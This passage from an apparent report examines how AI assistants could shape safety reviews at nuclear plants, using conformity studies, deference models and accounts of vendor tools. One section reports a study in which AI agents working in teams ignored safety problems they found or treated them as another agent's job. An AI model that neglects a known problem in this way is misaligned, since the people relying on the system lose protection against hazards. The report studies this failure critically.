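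*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment without a human majority, in which 127 people discussed questions with three AI agents. On questions with a correct answer, people changed their opinions most, and earliest, when all three agents opposed them. On questions of personal values, the agents' positions made little difference. Engineers could therefore be vulnerable to this pressure on the factual questions that a hazard analysis is meant to settle, such as whether a pipe can corrode.

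Uncertainty may make people conform more to robots. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed to robots more strongly when the answer was uncertain. It also mentions a study suggesting that people do not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability, so the findings are mixed.

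People would be right to give less weight to such agreement if the agents are copies of one model. Suppose each of three agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 98 per cent of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80 per cent of the time when they agree, the same as a single agent. Agents built on the same model and reading the same drawings are probably closer to 80 per cent.

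### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Some assistants are teams of AI agents that divide up a task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had such teams build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when a single agent did. The gap was much smaller with some other models.

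Agents in teams checked the whole system less often, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the system's safety requirements and appoint an agent as safety lead, with the ability to change any part of the software.

These were computer programs, so the result is not evidence about how engineers behave. But the failure resembles the Nimrod safety case, in which each organisation had a reason to think that another had checked. The remedy also resembles the nuclear industry's rule that one identifiable person is responsible for each important decision. A plant that uses several agents to draft a hazard analysis would be wise to have one of them check the whole analysis and to give an engineer the authority to reject it.

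### From paid strangers to accountable engineers

No published experiment appears to have compared expert safety reviews with and without an AI assistant. The closest evidence on group decisions therefore comes from people like those in the hiring task. The participants in that task were strangers who exchanged short messages for about eight minutes and earned $2.80 plus a possible $1.50 bonus.

Engineers differ from the strangers studied by Córdova and colleagues in ways that should reduce the benefit of an AI facilitator. A HAZOP already has a trained leader, and its guide words force the team to consider each deviation in turn. The members also know who the instrument engineer is. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more privately held facts when everyone knew which member was the expert on which candidate, so a HAZOP team may already have some of the advantage that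 the AI gave the strangers. Córdova and colleagues compared their facilitator only with having no facilitator, not with a trained human one.

Expertise does not eliminate the problem, however. In the 1990s, James Larson and colleagues studied medical teams whose members had each seen partly different information about a patient. The teams discussed facts known to everyone earlier and more than facts known to only one member. Engineers also have reasons to keep quiet that strangers in an online chat do not, including a manager in the room and a working relationship to protect.

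Accountability could help or hinder a review. An engineer who has to sign the worksheet may insist on seeing the evidence, but may also welcome unanimity because it spreads the blame. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be held accountable, and those pilots made no fewer errors on average, so relying on accountability alone would be unwise.

The effect on agreement seems more likely to carry over to safety reviews than the gain in accuracy. The gain depended on there being a right answer, a known rule for finding it, and facts that the members held between them. In a hazard analysis, the decisive fact may be one that nobody in the room knows, so sharing information will not reveal it. A tidy summary can make a group feel ready to decide without any of these conditions. A team could use an assistant to draw out quiet members and list the facts, but not let it summarise the group's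 conclusion or suggest that the group has reached one.

Testing whether an assistant increases wrong agreement could take thousands of engineers. If the true rise were from 17 to 25 per cent, as in the hiring experiment, researchers would need about 450 groups in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or 5,400 engineers in groups of six. A more practical trial would have a few dozen teams each review many nodes, some with planted faults, and use the assistant on a random half of the nodes. Decisions by the same team are not independent, so 900 decisions from these teams would provide less information than one decision from each of 900 teams. The researchers should also record each engineer's view before and after the discussion, to see how often the assistant helped a lone doubter persuade the team or helped the team silence the doubter.

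## Mathematical models of a review that uses AI

Each of the experiments so far measured one or two effects, such as trust in a wrong draft or the tendency to agree with a majority. In a real review, these effects would act together, along with those of the schedule and the engineers' skill. A mathematical model can combine them, but its author has to guess the size of any effect that nobody has measured.

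### The competence shadow

Siddique uses "competence shadow" for the way an AI-written analysis narrows engineers' thinking, so that they never consider some of the hazards it left out. He describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for the share of an engineer's ability to find missing hazards that remains after the mechanism acts.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Share that remains |
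|---|---|---|
| Framing | Thinks of hazards that fit the draft's categories and struggles to think of others | 0.8 |
| Verifying | Spends most of the effort checking rows that exist, not looking for missing ones | 0.3 |
| Doubt | Drops some of their own findings because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Shorter schedule | Has less time, because managers saw the draft appear in minutes | 0.6 |

The product of the four shares is about 0.10. Siddique also supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and that the AI finds 65 per cent. After reading the draft, the engineer would find only about 9 per cent of the hazards missing from it. Siddique chose all of these numbers as illustrations and acknowledges that nobody has measured the four shares in safety engineering.

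Some evidence supports the framing mechanism. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a fault tree. Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews swayed people more when they read it before the reviews than after, whereas the reviews had the same influence in either position. That study concerned shoppers rather than safety engineers, but Ziadeh and Knoche report much the same pattern for AI recommendations.

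The result for a whole review follows in a few steps. Let A be the share of hazards the AI finds, h the share an engineer finds alone, and s the share of ability that remains. If the engineer keeps every correct row in the draft, the two together find

Q = A + (1 − A)sh

With Siddique's numbers, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the engineer alone. The draft does no harm overall if Q is at least h. Rearranging gives

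A ≥ h(1 − s) / (1 − sh)

The AI would therefore have to find about 84 per cent of the hazards, almost as many as the engineer. (Siddique derives the same condition but gives the threshold as 74 per cent, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

The least convincing number is the 0.3 for verifying, which assumes that hazards found are proportional to effort. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards first, so 30 per cent of the effort might find far more than 30 per cent of all hazards. But doubling the figure to 0.6 only raises the result from 68 to 71 per cent, so this guess has little effect on the result.

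The formula also counts only hazards found or missed. It does not account for relying on a safeguard that does not exist, rating a hazard's severity too low, or stopping the plant because of an invented hazard.

### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four arrangements by the percentage of hazards found. The result is 68 per cent when the AI drafts first and engineers review the draft, and 88 per cent when engineers and AI work separately and a lead analyst then merges their lists. It is 84 per cent when the AI does only clerical work, such as formatting and cross-references to standards, and 90 per cent when an engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps.

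These figures are not quite comparable. The 68 per cent is for one reviewer whose schedule has been cut by 40 per cent, while the 88 per cent is for three engineers with a full schedule. The 90 per cent also assumes a full schedule, although Siddique writes that time pressure affects this arrangement too. The table below keeps his other numbers and applies both schedules to every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Full schedule | 40% less time |
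|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts first, one reviewer | 70% | 68% |
| AI drafts first, three reviewers | 78% | 73% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately | 88% | 85% |
| One engineer, AI does clerical work only | 84% | 50% |
| One engineer first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

The order of work makes a large difference on a full schedule, as Siddique argues, but on the short schedule an engineer who goes first does no better than one who starts from the draft. With these numbers, going first is better only if the engineer keeps more than about 63 per cent of the normal time, and the engineer needs about 92 per cent to match an unhurried engineer with no AI. A plant that has its engineers go first and then shortens its reviews could lose the whole benefit. The table also suggests that a hurried organisation might like AI drafts because they help it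 find more than a hurried engineer would alone.

Siddique's formulas do not support his claim that a tool's effect depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". If the AI found 90 per cent of the hazards instead of 65, a review in which it drafted first would find 91 per cent even on the short schedule, and one in which it looked for gaps afterwards would find 92 per cent on the full schedule. The order of work matters most when the AI misses many hazards that engineers would find.

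His figure for separate work depends almost entirely on his guess that blind spots common to everyone hide 12 per cent of the hazards. This guess is also inconsistent with another, because the formula gives 77.5 per cent for one engineer without AI, not the 85 per cent he assumes. Correcting this error would strengthen the case for separate work.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses ten real datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgments of fake videos, to calculate what would happen if a person and an AI each decided alone and a second person settled any disagreement. This method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to the person who decides. In cases where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing the advice, because the second person, also working unaided, often made the same mistake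 as the AI.

This is a reason not to settle disagreements in a hazard analysis by vote. If either the engineer or the AI lists a hazard, the team can leave it open until someone checks it. Siddique's arrangement for separate work starts from such a combined list, but his lead analyst then has to resolve conflicts and could still drop a real hazard.

### When the whole team defers

In Siddique's formula for AI drafts, each reviewer is less able, but reviewers still find or miss things independently. Adding reviewers therefore always helps, although it would take ten using AI on the short schedule to match one unhurried engineer without it. In reality, reviewers who have read the same draft may all miss the same gap. A simpler model can isolate this effect.

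Suppose each of n reviewers would miss a particular hazard with probability m, and the AI misses it with probability a. If the AI lists the hazard, the team keeps it. If the AI misses it, then with probability c everyone takes its absence from the draft as a sign that there is nothing to find, and nobody looks. Otherwise they all look as carefully as they would have without the draft. The team then misses the hazard with probability

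a[c + (1 − c)mⁿ]

With m, a and c all at 0.3, the results are:

| Reviewers | No AI | AI, shared deference | AI, nobody defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The same assistant halves a lone reviewer's misses but makes a four-person team's misses 11 times as frequent. The lone reviewer had no colleague to catch mistakes, so even an unreliable second check helps. The team already had four separate checks, and it loses all of them when its members all defer to the assistant, as sometimes happens. A company that tried the assistant on individual engineers could therefore see a clear improvement, then introduce it to teams and make their reviews worse.

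Adding more reviewers cannot bring the result below a × c, which is 9 per cent here. Reliability engineers know this kind of lower limit from plants where one cause, such as a flood, disables every backup pump. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that audit other systems built on the same AI.

For the assistant to do no harm, the deference probability must satisfy

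c ≤ mⁿ(1 − a) / [a(1 − mⁿ)]

This limit is 23 per cent for two reviewers and 1.9 per cent for four, so a team of four could defer together on fewer than one in 50 of the hazards the AI misses. The other option is to improve the AI, but if c stayed at 30 per cent, the AI could miss no more than about 2.6 per cent of hazards.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers deferring together. If each of the four deferred 30 per cent of the time independently of the others, they would miss 2 per cent of hazards instead of 9 per cent. Berger and colleagues found that people with a correct answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one in about 20 per cent of cases. That figure can't simply be used for c, because it is a rate for individuals in tasks where the AI gave an explicit answer. A missing row is easier to overlook than a wrong answer, but colleagues can remind one another to look for missing rows.

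Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found the same reversal in experimental data in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike, and people lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. When the researchers simulated groups from these answers, the groups with AI advice were far less effective than those without it.

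The team would miss less if some engineers made their own lists before seeing the draft. If one of the four never sees it and always does their own search, the team's miss rate falls from 9.2 to 2.9 per cent. With two such engineers, it falls to 1 per cent, close to the 0.8 per cent for the team without AI.

### Hazards that are hard for everyone

The 0.8 per cent figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the four engineers miss hazards independently. Reviewers tend to miss the same hazards even if they never speak to each other, because some hazards are harder to see than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits this insight to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied separately written versions of a program. The more the difficulty varies between inputs, the more often the versions fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently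 wrote 27 versions to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues apply the idea to repeated checks of the same program and conclude that assuming independence always gives overly optimistic results.

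Breast cancer screening shows how strong this dependence can be among experts. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid that marked suspicious areas. Without the aid, 44 of them missed about 10 per cent of the 45 easier cancers and 71 per cent of the 15 harder ones. The researchers had sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them, so a gap between the two groups was inevitable. But the sorting did not use the aid's results, and the aid also failed more often on the harder cancers (73 per cent) than on the easier ones (18 per cent).

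The deference model can use similar figures. Suppose each reviewer misses two-thirds of the hazards with probability 0.1 and the remaining third with probability 0.7. The average probability of a miss is still 0.3, but four reviewers who never confer now miss 8 per cent of all hazards, ten times as many as before. The table shows how often a team of four misses a hazard. As before, a and c average 0.3, except in the column where nobody defers.

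| | No AI | AI, shared deference | AI, two engineers never see the draft | AI, nobody defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards equally hard | 0.8% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Some hazards harder for people | 8.0% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| The same hazards also harder for the AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 7.4% | 5.6% |

Shared deference still makes the team worse in every row, but by much less once some hazards are harder than others, because the unaided team is then less effective than the independent calculation suggested. The limit on c rises from 1.9 per cent to about 20 per cent if the hard hazards are hard only for people, and to about 10 per cent if they are also hard for the AI. This considerably weakens the case against AI drafts. Withholding the draft from two engineers also achieves less than it first appeared to, because in the last row their team does only slightly better than one with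 no AI.

An assistant is therefore most useful if its mistakes differ from the engineers'. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives an example of a cancer detection aid, using invented but realistic numbers. Reducing the aid's failures tenfold on easy cases, which made up 90 per cent of the total, lowered the share of cancers missed only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on the rare difficult cases lowered it to 17.1 per cent. A developer who tunes an assistant to do well on the average row of a worksheet may be improving it mainly on hazards the team would have found anyway.

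Giving each engineer a different assistant only partly restores independence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that different AI models tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different families. Using several systems can still catch more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If hazard analysis is similar, extra assistants would help least with missing rows. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a team that pools several assistants' lists would have to work through every assistant's.

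The mammography study also shows that an aid can affect experts differently. With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. These effects cancelled out in the original analysis, which found no significant change. The result for the best readers needs repeating because it rests on six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. If it holds for hazard analysis, the corrosion specialist should perhaps be the last to see the draft.

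### The pump decision

An assistant can also change a decision about a hazard that everyone has noticed. In the case of the vibrating pump, a conservative team multiplies three pessimistic figures to get the upper end of its range, and continues operating only if the result is below 0.5 per cent. The second column of figures below shows what could happen if an assistant wrote reassuringly about each step. The third shows what could happen if it then listed a fault that might affect both pumps.

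| Upper end for each step | Original | After reassurance | After a shared fault is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump fails within three weeks | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| The backup pump is unavailable | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Operators fail to restore cooling in time | 40% | 21% | 21% |
| All three together | 2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Decision under the conservative rule | Stop | Run | Stop |

The team's best estimate stays at 0.3 per cent. The assistant might reassure the engineers that this kind of vibration usually develops slowly, that backup pumps of this type have a good record, and that operators train for a loss of cooling. These points sound sensible, but none is a new measurement from the plant. After reading them, the engineers put each worst case only just above their best estimate, and their decision reverses.

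This could happen without anyone feeling they had taken a bigger risk. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who received AI advice became more confident in their choices, even on tasks with no objectively correct answer. In the pump case, a more confident person would give a narrower range, which would permit the plant to run.

An assistant can sometimes give engineers a legitimate reason to narrow a range. If it finds a record that mechanics tested the backup pump yesterday, the engineers have learned something, even though the plant already had the record. A team could therefore require a checkable fact for every reduction in an upper figure. In the three-step example, the assistant has to reassure the team about every step to bring the total below 0.5 per cent, so the team would have three chances to notice that such a fact is missing.

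The shared fault has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant points out that both pumps may have received grease from the same contaminated batch. The engineers think this unlikely, so they leave their best estimate alone, but they can no longer rule out that the same fault will stop both pumps. The upper end of the range for the backup rises to 60 per cent, and the cautious decision is to stop or to find out more. Someone can look up the batch numbers, perhaps within the hour. If the numbers differ, the range narrows again, this time for a good reason, and the pump can run.

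An assistant could also widen the range without good reason. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of a fault tree more important when they saw it split into two. An assistant that lists "contaminated grease" and "bearing lubrication failure" in separate rows might make one fault seem like two and cause a needless stop. The team should check for this too, but it can do so after widening the range, whereas it should wait for the evidence before narrowing it.

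### Getting the numbers

A plant can use these formulas to find which quantities matter and how small c would have to be, but it has to get the values from its own reviews. It could remove known hazards from AI drafts, as in the reliance drills described earlier, and count how often the whole team fails to notice. To estimate m as well, each engineer would need to list the hazards for some nodes alone, without seeing a draft. Comparing those lists would also show how often engineers miss the same hazards.

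The number of trials needed depends on the limit for c. With four independent reviewers, the plant would have to show that c is below about 2 per cent. If the team never deferred in 150 trials with a removed hazard, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range would still be about 2 per cent. A limit of 20 per cent would need only about 15 trials without any deference.

The choice of hazards to remove would affect the result. In the example by Strigini and colleagues, people using the aid missed 23.5 per cent of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cases were difficult, but 18.9 per cent in ordinary use, where a tenth were difficult. A plant that removed only obvious hazards would make its review look more reliable than it is. Strigini and colleagues also warn that people may change how they use an aid as it improves or they get used to it, so a value of c measured in the first month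 may be too low a year later.

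## AI assistants in use at nuclear plants and regulators

Vendors offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors in 2026, and most of the plants accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article says that the language models from two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That seems to be true of the controls, but Nuclearn sells software that classifies how serious a reported fault is, and both companies are moving towards giving advice on faulty equipment.

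### NIVA

The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026. Its partners were INPO, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, INPO standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of similar past events and lets the user ask questions about them. A search model trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data finds the relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the answers include citations staff can check.

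NIVA does not approve or reject anything, so the engineer or operator who asks it a question remains responsible for the decision. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA is meant for "more informed decision-making and problem-solving", and that Atomic Canyon's founder wants it to help workers do more without replacing them.

Plants, including those of Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Atomic Canyon and Constellation described the benefits in general terms, but neither seems to have published an accuracy rate or a measured time saving. There may have been no agreed way to measure accuracy, since Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* noted in September 2025 that the industry lacked standard benchmarks for the quality and reliability of such products. Atomic Canyon,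 which sells these products, has joined Idaho National Laboratory to develop benchmarks for them.

NIVA's developers plan a third assistant that would come much closer to making a safety judgment. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, lists "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", which would include plans for a vibrating pump. Austin scheduled this assistant for the second quarter of 2026, but by August Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot later in the year.

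Austin marked every screenshot in the slides as unverified output. A similar label would probably not be enough at a plant, because putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulator. INPO sponsors the project and also published DM.2, so it is well placed to insist that every plan list what nobody has yet shown to be safe.

### How a document search can shape a judgment

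NIVA could be defended on the grounds that it only searches documents and leaves the thinking to people. Searching is safer than having a model answer from its training data alone. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that general models tend to invent answers when pressed for details such as safety margins. The university's own assistant gives a source and page number for its information.

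But the search also determines which records people read. Suppose an engineer asks about running the pump until the next outage, and the database holds 50 relevant events, five of which ended in a pump failure. If the assistant bases its answer on ten of the 50, and its ranking is unrelated to how the events ended, there is a 31 per cent chance that it will include none of the failures. The engineer could check all ten citations, find them accurate, and still underestimate how often such events end in failure.

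A real ranking would not be random, and it could err toward caution or toward continued operation. Plants write these records mainly about things that went wrong, so a search for "pump vibration" might return an alarming list and make the team more cautious, while a search for reasons to keep running might return the plants that did so without trouble. The wording of the summary matters too, because an accurate sentence such as "Other plants continued to operate with extra monitoring" could be enough to convince a busy reader to keep running.

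The assistant could reduce this problem by stating how many relevant records it found, how many it used, and how many of those ended in failure. The engineer could also run a second search for evidence against the first answer.

### Screening reports of plant problems

Nuclearn's screening software is used closer to a safety decision. US nuclear plants must promptly identify and correct conditions that could affect safety. These range from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. Staff write a condition report about each problem, and a screening committee then typically decides how serious it is, who should deal with it and how much effort it deserves.

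This process is the plant's corrective action program. According to slides from an NRC workshop, the program is a cornerstone of reactor oversight and informs inspection planning. If the committee puts a report in the lowest category, both inspectors and the plant may therefore give the problem less attention.

The most detailed account of automated screening is EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022). Nuclearn wrote it under contract, so it is a vendor's account, and it predates ChatGPT. The software learns from tens of thousands of old reports and the decisions people made about them. It then predicts the same decisions for a new report and gives its confidence in each. If the confidence is above a threshold, the report can skip the committee.

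One unnamed utility showed the software's predictions to its committee for about a year, then let about 10 per cent of reports bypass the committee. Those reports went straight to managers for review, with the classification already filled in. *Backlogs are risk*, on Nuclearn's website, now assumes that the software screens about half of all reports. At the company's figures of 40 reports a day and 15 minutes per report, this would save roughly 1,800 hours a year.

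The 2022 report derives the threshold from costs. Let V be the value of automating a report correctly and C the cost of automating it wrongly. Automation pays when the confidence is at least

C / (V + C)

With V at $100 and C at $2,400, the threshold is 96 per cent. This is an expected-cost rule like the one in the pump case, and the answer depends heavily on C. According to the report, estimates usually count only direct costs, such as reclassifying the report later and spending the wrong amount of effort on it. Keeping V at $100 and raising C gives much stricter thresholds:

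| Cost of a wrong classification | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| $2,400 | 96% |
| $24,000 | 99.6% |
| $240,000 | 99.96% |

A single value of C also doesn't distinguish between rating a problem too high and rating it too low. Rating a loose handrail too high might waste an afternoon, but rating a corroding pipe too low could cost far more than $2,400. A plant could therefore set a higher threshold for predictions that a problem is minor.

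Nuclearn recommends that plants start with a "conservative bias", using very high confidence thresholds rather than the cost-optimal one, and increase automation gradually. One reason is that the software's stated confidence is almost always miscalibrated. Another is that a visible error could damage trust in the system and attract the regulator's attention. The company also suggests rules that send some reports, such as those that mention safety culture, to people regardless of the software's confidence.

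It argues that plants should compare the software with human screeners, who also make mistakes. That is fair, although its estimate that people get most decisions right 95 to 99 per cent of the time is based on anecdotal experience. If a plant automated the screening of 20 reports a day, or 7,300 a year, software with 96 per cent accuracy would get about 290 wrong. At the estimated rates, people would get between 73 and 365 wrong.

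Even with equal error rates, the two would not be equally safe, because the software may repeat one mistake on every similar report. Software trained on Davis-Besse's earlier decisions, for example, might have rated each new clogged filter as routine with high confidence.

To find such errors, Nuclearn recommends sending a random sample of automated reports through the normal process without telling reviewers which ones they are. The sample needs to be large. If the software wrongly dismissed a serious condition in one automated report in 1,000, it would make about seven such errors a year, and a 5 per cent sample would miss all seven about 70 per cent of the time.

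Uncertainty can also be lost when the software sends its result to a plant database. These databases generally have no place for a probability, so "70 per cent likely to be an equipment reliability issue" may be recorded as a plain "yes". Nuclearn recommends at least marking these entries as automated, and preferably displaying the probability.

Other developers make strong claims for similar tools. Jensen Hughes' *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities* advertises up to 80 per cent less review time. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, a developer says his system "outperformed the human every time". A plant would still need to know how often each tool rates a serious problem as minor.

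### Changes a plant can make without permission

Nuclearn also wants to automate reviews under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which plants use to decide whether they can change equipment or procedures without asking the agency first. Fox, in *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, slides by the company's chief executive, assesses the three stages:

| Stage | Relative number of cases | Fox's assessment of AI |
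|---|---|---|
| Does section 50.59 apply to the change? | 100 | Deployable today |
| Does the change need a full evaluation? | 10 | Deployable today |
| Full evaluation: does it need NRC approval? | 1 | Possible, but hard to match engineers' rigour |

Fox gives an example of how a general model can fail. Claude Opus 4.1 had to screen a case in which a plant had missed a scheduled turbine valve test. It produced four plausible screening questions, but the industry's guidance has only two, and they are different. An engineer who did not know the guidance well might not have noticed the error.

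Nuclearn's system divides the first stage into more than 20 steps and makes over 80 calls to a language model. One of its AI agents is assigned to challenge the analysis. Fox answers "Maybe" on his slide to whether the finished report is technically rigorous enough. He is more confident that the system speeds up an engineer's research.

Fox is most cautious about the final stage, but few changes reach it. If the AI wrongly concludes at the second stage that a change needs no full evaluation, engineers may never do one. Fox lists peer checking, independent verification and management approval among the checks people already use, and proposes that AI agents copy some of them. Agents built on the same model are not independent of each other, so a person would still need to do the independent verification. That verification will matter more if the NRC's proposed rules let plants make more changes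 without approval.

*Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) also reports Nuclearn's claim that its language model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Such pumps help cool a reactor after it shuts down. The claim could be true, but outsiders would need to know what the model suggested and how engineers tested that suggestion to judge whether it led to a cautious decision.

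### Licensing reviews at the NRC

The NRC uses AI to help review what companies submit. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight. FedScoop reports that it is one of two AI uses the agency lists as deployed. According to NRC's *Licensing efficiencies*, staff are also trying a generative tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment plant, and they use Microsoft Copilot to find precedents and compare documents.

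*Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening review times. The figure of "months" comes from the headline. This is the agency's assessment of its own programme, and the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes. The NRC has also started to draft safety evaluations earlier and has cut its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15 per cent. That percentage is a reduction in planned time, so it does not measure what AI saved.

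NRC staff still make the decisions, and the agency says that AI "is not used as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation". But an assistant can influence a judgment without replacing it. Precedents mostly show what the agency has accepted, so a reviewer who asks only for precedents may get a list that favours approval. Also searching for requests that the agency rejected, or that companies withdrew, would give a more balanced picture.

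Companies and laboratories are also using AI to prepare license applications. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reported that Idaho National Laboratory would use a Microsoft tool to draft safety documents. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a successful demonstration of AI for licensing documents with Microsoft and Everstar. If the applicant and the NRC rely on similar models, both may overlook the same hazard.

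Reviewers' questions offer some protection. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, describes an analysis of more than 1,200 documents about advanced reactors, which found that requests for information and audits dominate the exchanges between the NRC and applicants. Dave contrasts the seven years that the NuScale design took with the 18 months that the government now requires. Some questions are surely avoidable, and AI could help applicants answer them in advance. But a drop in questions would look like progress even if reviewers had stopped asking some important ones.

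### Evidence of influence on decisions

No published data seem to show whether any of these tools has made a plant or the NRC more or less cautious. Plants do not appear to have disclosed how often staff override the software, or how the share of reports rated serious changed after they adopted it. No published inspection finding or incident report appears to attribute a poor decision to an assistant.

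The lack of such findings is only weak reassurance, because an inspector might have no way to tell that the software had changed someone's mind. If a committee member would have rated a fault as serious but accepted the software's rating of "minor", the plant's record might show only "minor".

Some plants may have better evidence in their own files. EPRI's 2022 report recommends that plants first use the software only for recommendations and record which fields people change. Those records would show how often staff override the software, and in which direction. But the committee at the utility described above worked from forms the software had already filled in, so an unchanged field could mean either that members agreed or that they did not check. The plant could find out which by having the committee rate some reports before seeing the software's prediction.

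The same report says that some of the utility's staff kept choosing the codes themselves when they had to open a separate program and copy its suggestions by hand. This may reflect an awkward tool more than distrust. The report also says that people commonly object to automating any report if there is a risk of a single error, and calls this unrealistic. Demanding perfection is unrealistic, but a plant that dismisses the objection could also miss a sensible request for evidence about how automation handles serious reports.

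There seems to be no published survey or interview study of how much nuclear safety engineers trust these assistants or how often they check the answers. The 2022 report surveys eight unnamed utilities, but only on their approach to automation, its current status and their plans. Eight utilities cannot represent the whole industry, and the company that wrote the report sells the software.

Engineers answering a survey might not remember accurately what they saw, as Mosier and colleagues found with pilots. Comparing the engineers' answers with logs of how often they opened the cited documents would help, although opening a document does not prove that someone read it carefully.

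### The regulators' position

In September 2024 the NRC published joint principles with Canada and the United Kingdom for the safe and secure use of AI in nuclear applications. The following month it issued a report on whether its rules had gaps. NRC data scientist Matt Dennis said the rules were "fairly flexible enough to adapt", although the agency was looking at more concise requirements (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). A working group was still discussing guidance in September 2025 (Dennis, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, 2025). In November 2026 the NRC still described its approach as evolving.

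The boundary between regulated and unregulated uses may matter more than the general principles. Bales and Hall (2025) say in their NRC slides, *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, that many of the industry's uses were in unregulated activities and that regulated uses would come soon. In a 2022 report, Nuclearn expected the NRC to concentrate on technologies that directly affect the plant and to be less concerned with "administrative processes such as CAP", the corrective action program. If it does, software that helps decide which faults get attention could receive less scrutiny than software that adjusts a valve. But in the same report, Nuclearn calls the program a regulated process that needs monitoring and auditing.

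EPRI Journal (2025) describes a more careful use of AI in equipment inspections, where a model searches inspection data for possible flaws and passes them to an analyst. Its developers chose to err towards detection by tuning it to flag even slight irregularities, and in field trials it flagged about 3 per cent of the data. An analyst could still miss a flaw in the remaining 97 per cent. The model does not keep learning while in use, so its behaviour should not drift from what its developers tested. A company that builds a screening tool or a troubleshooting assistant could also err towards detection and publish the results.

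### The dispute over speed

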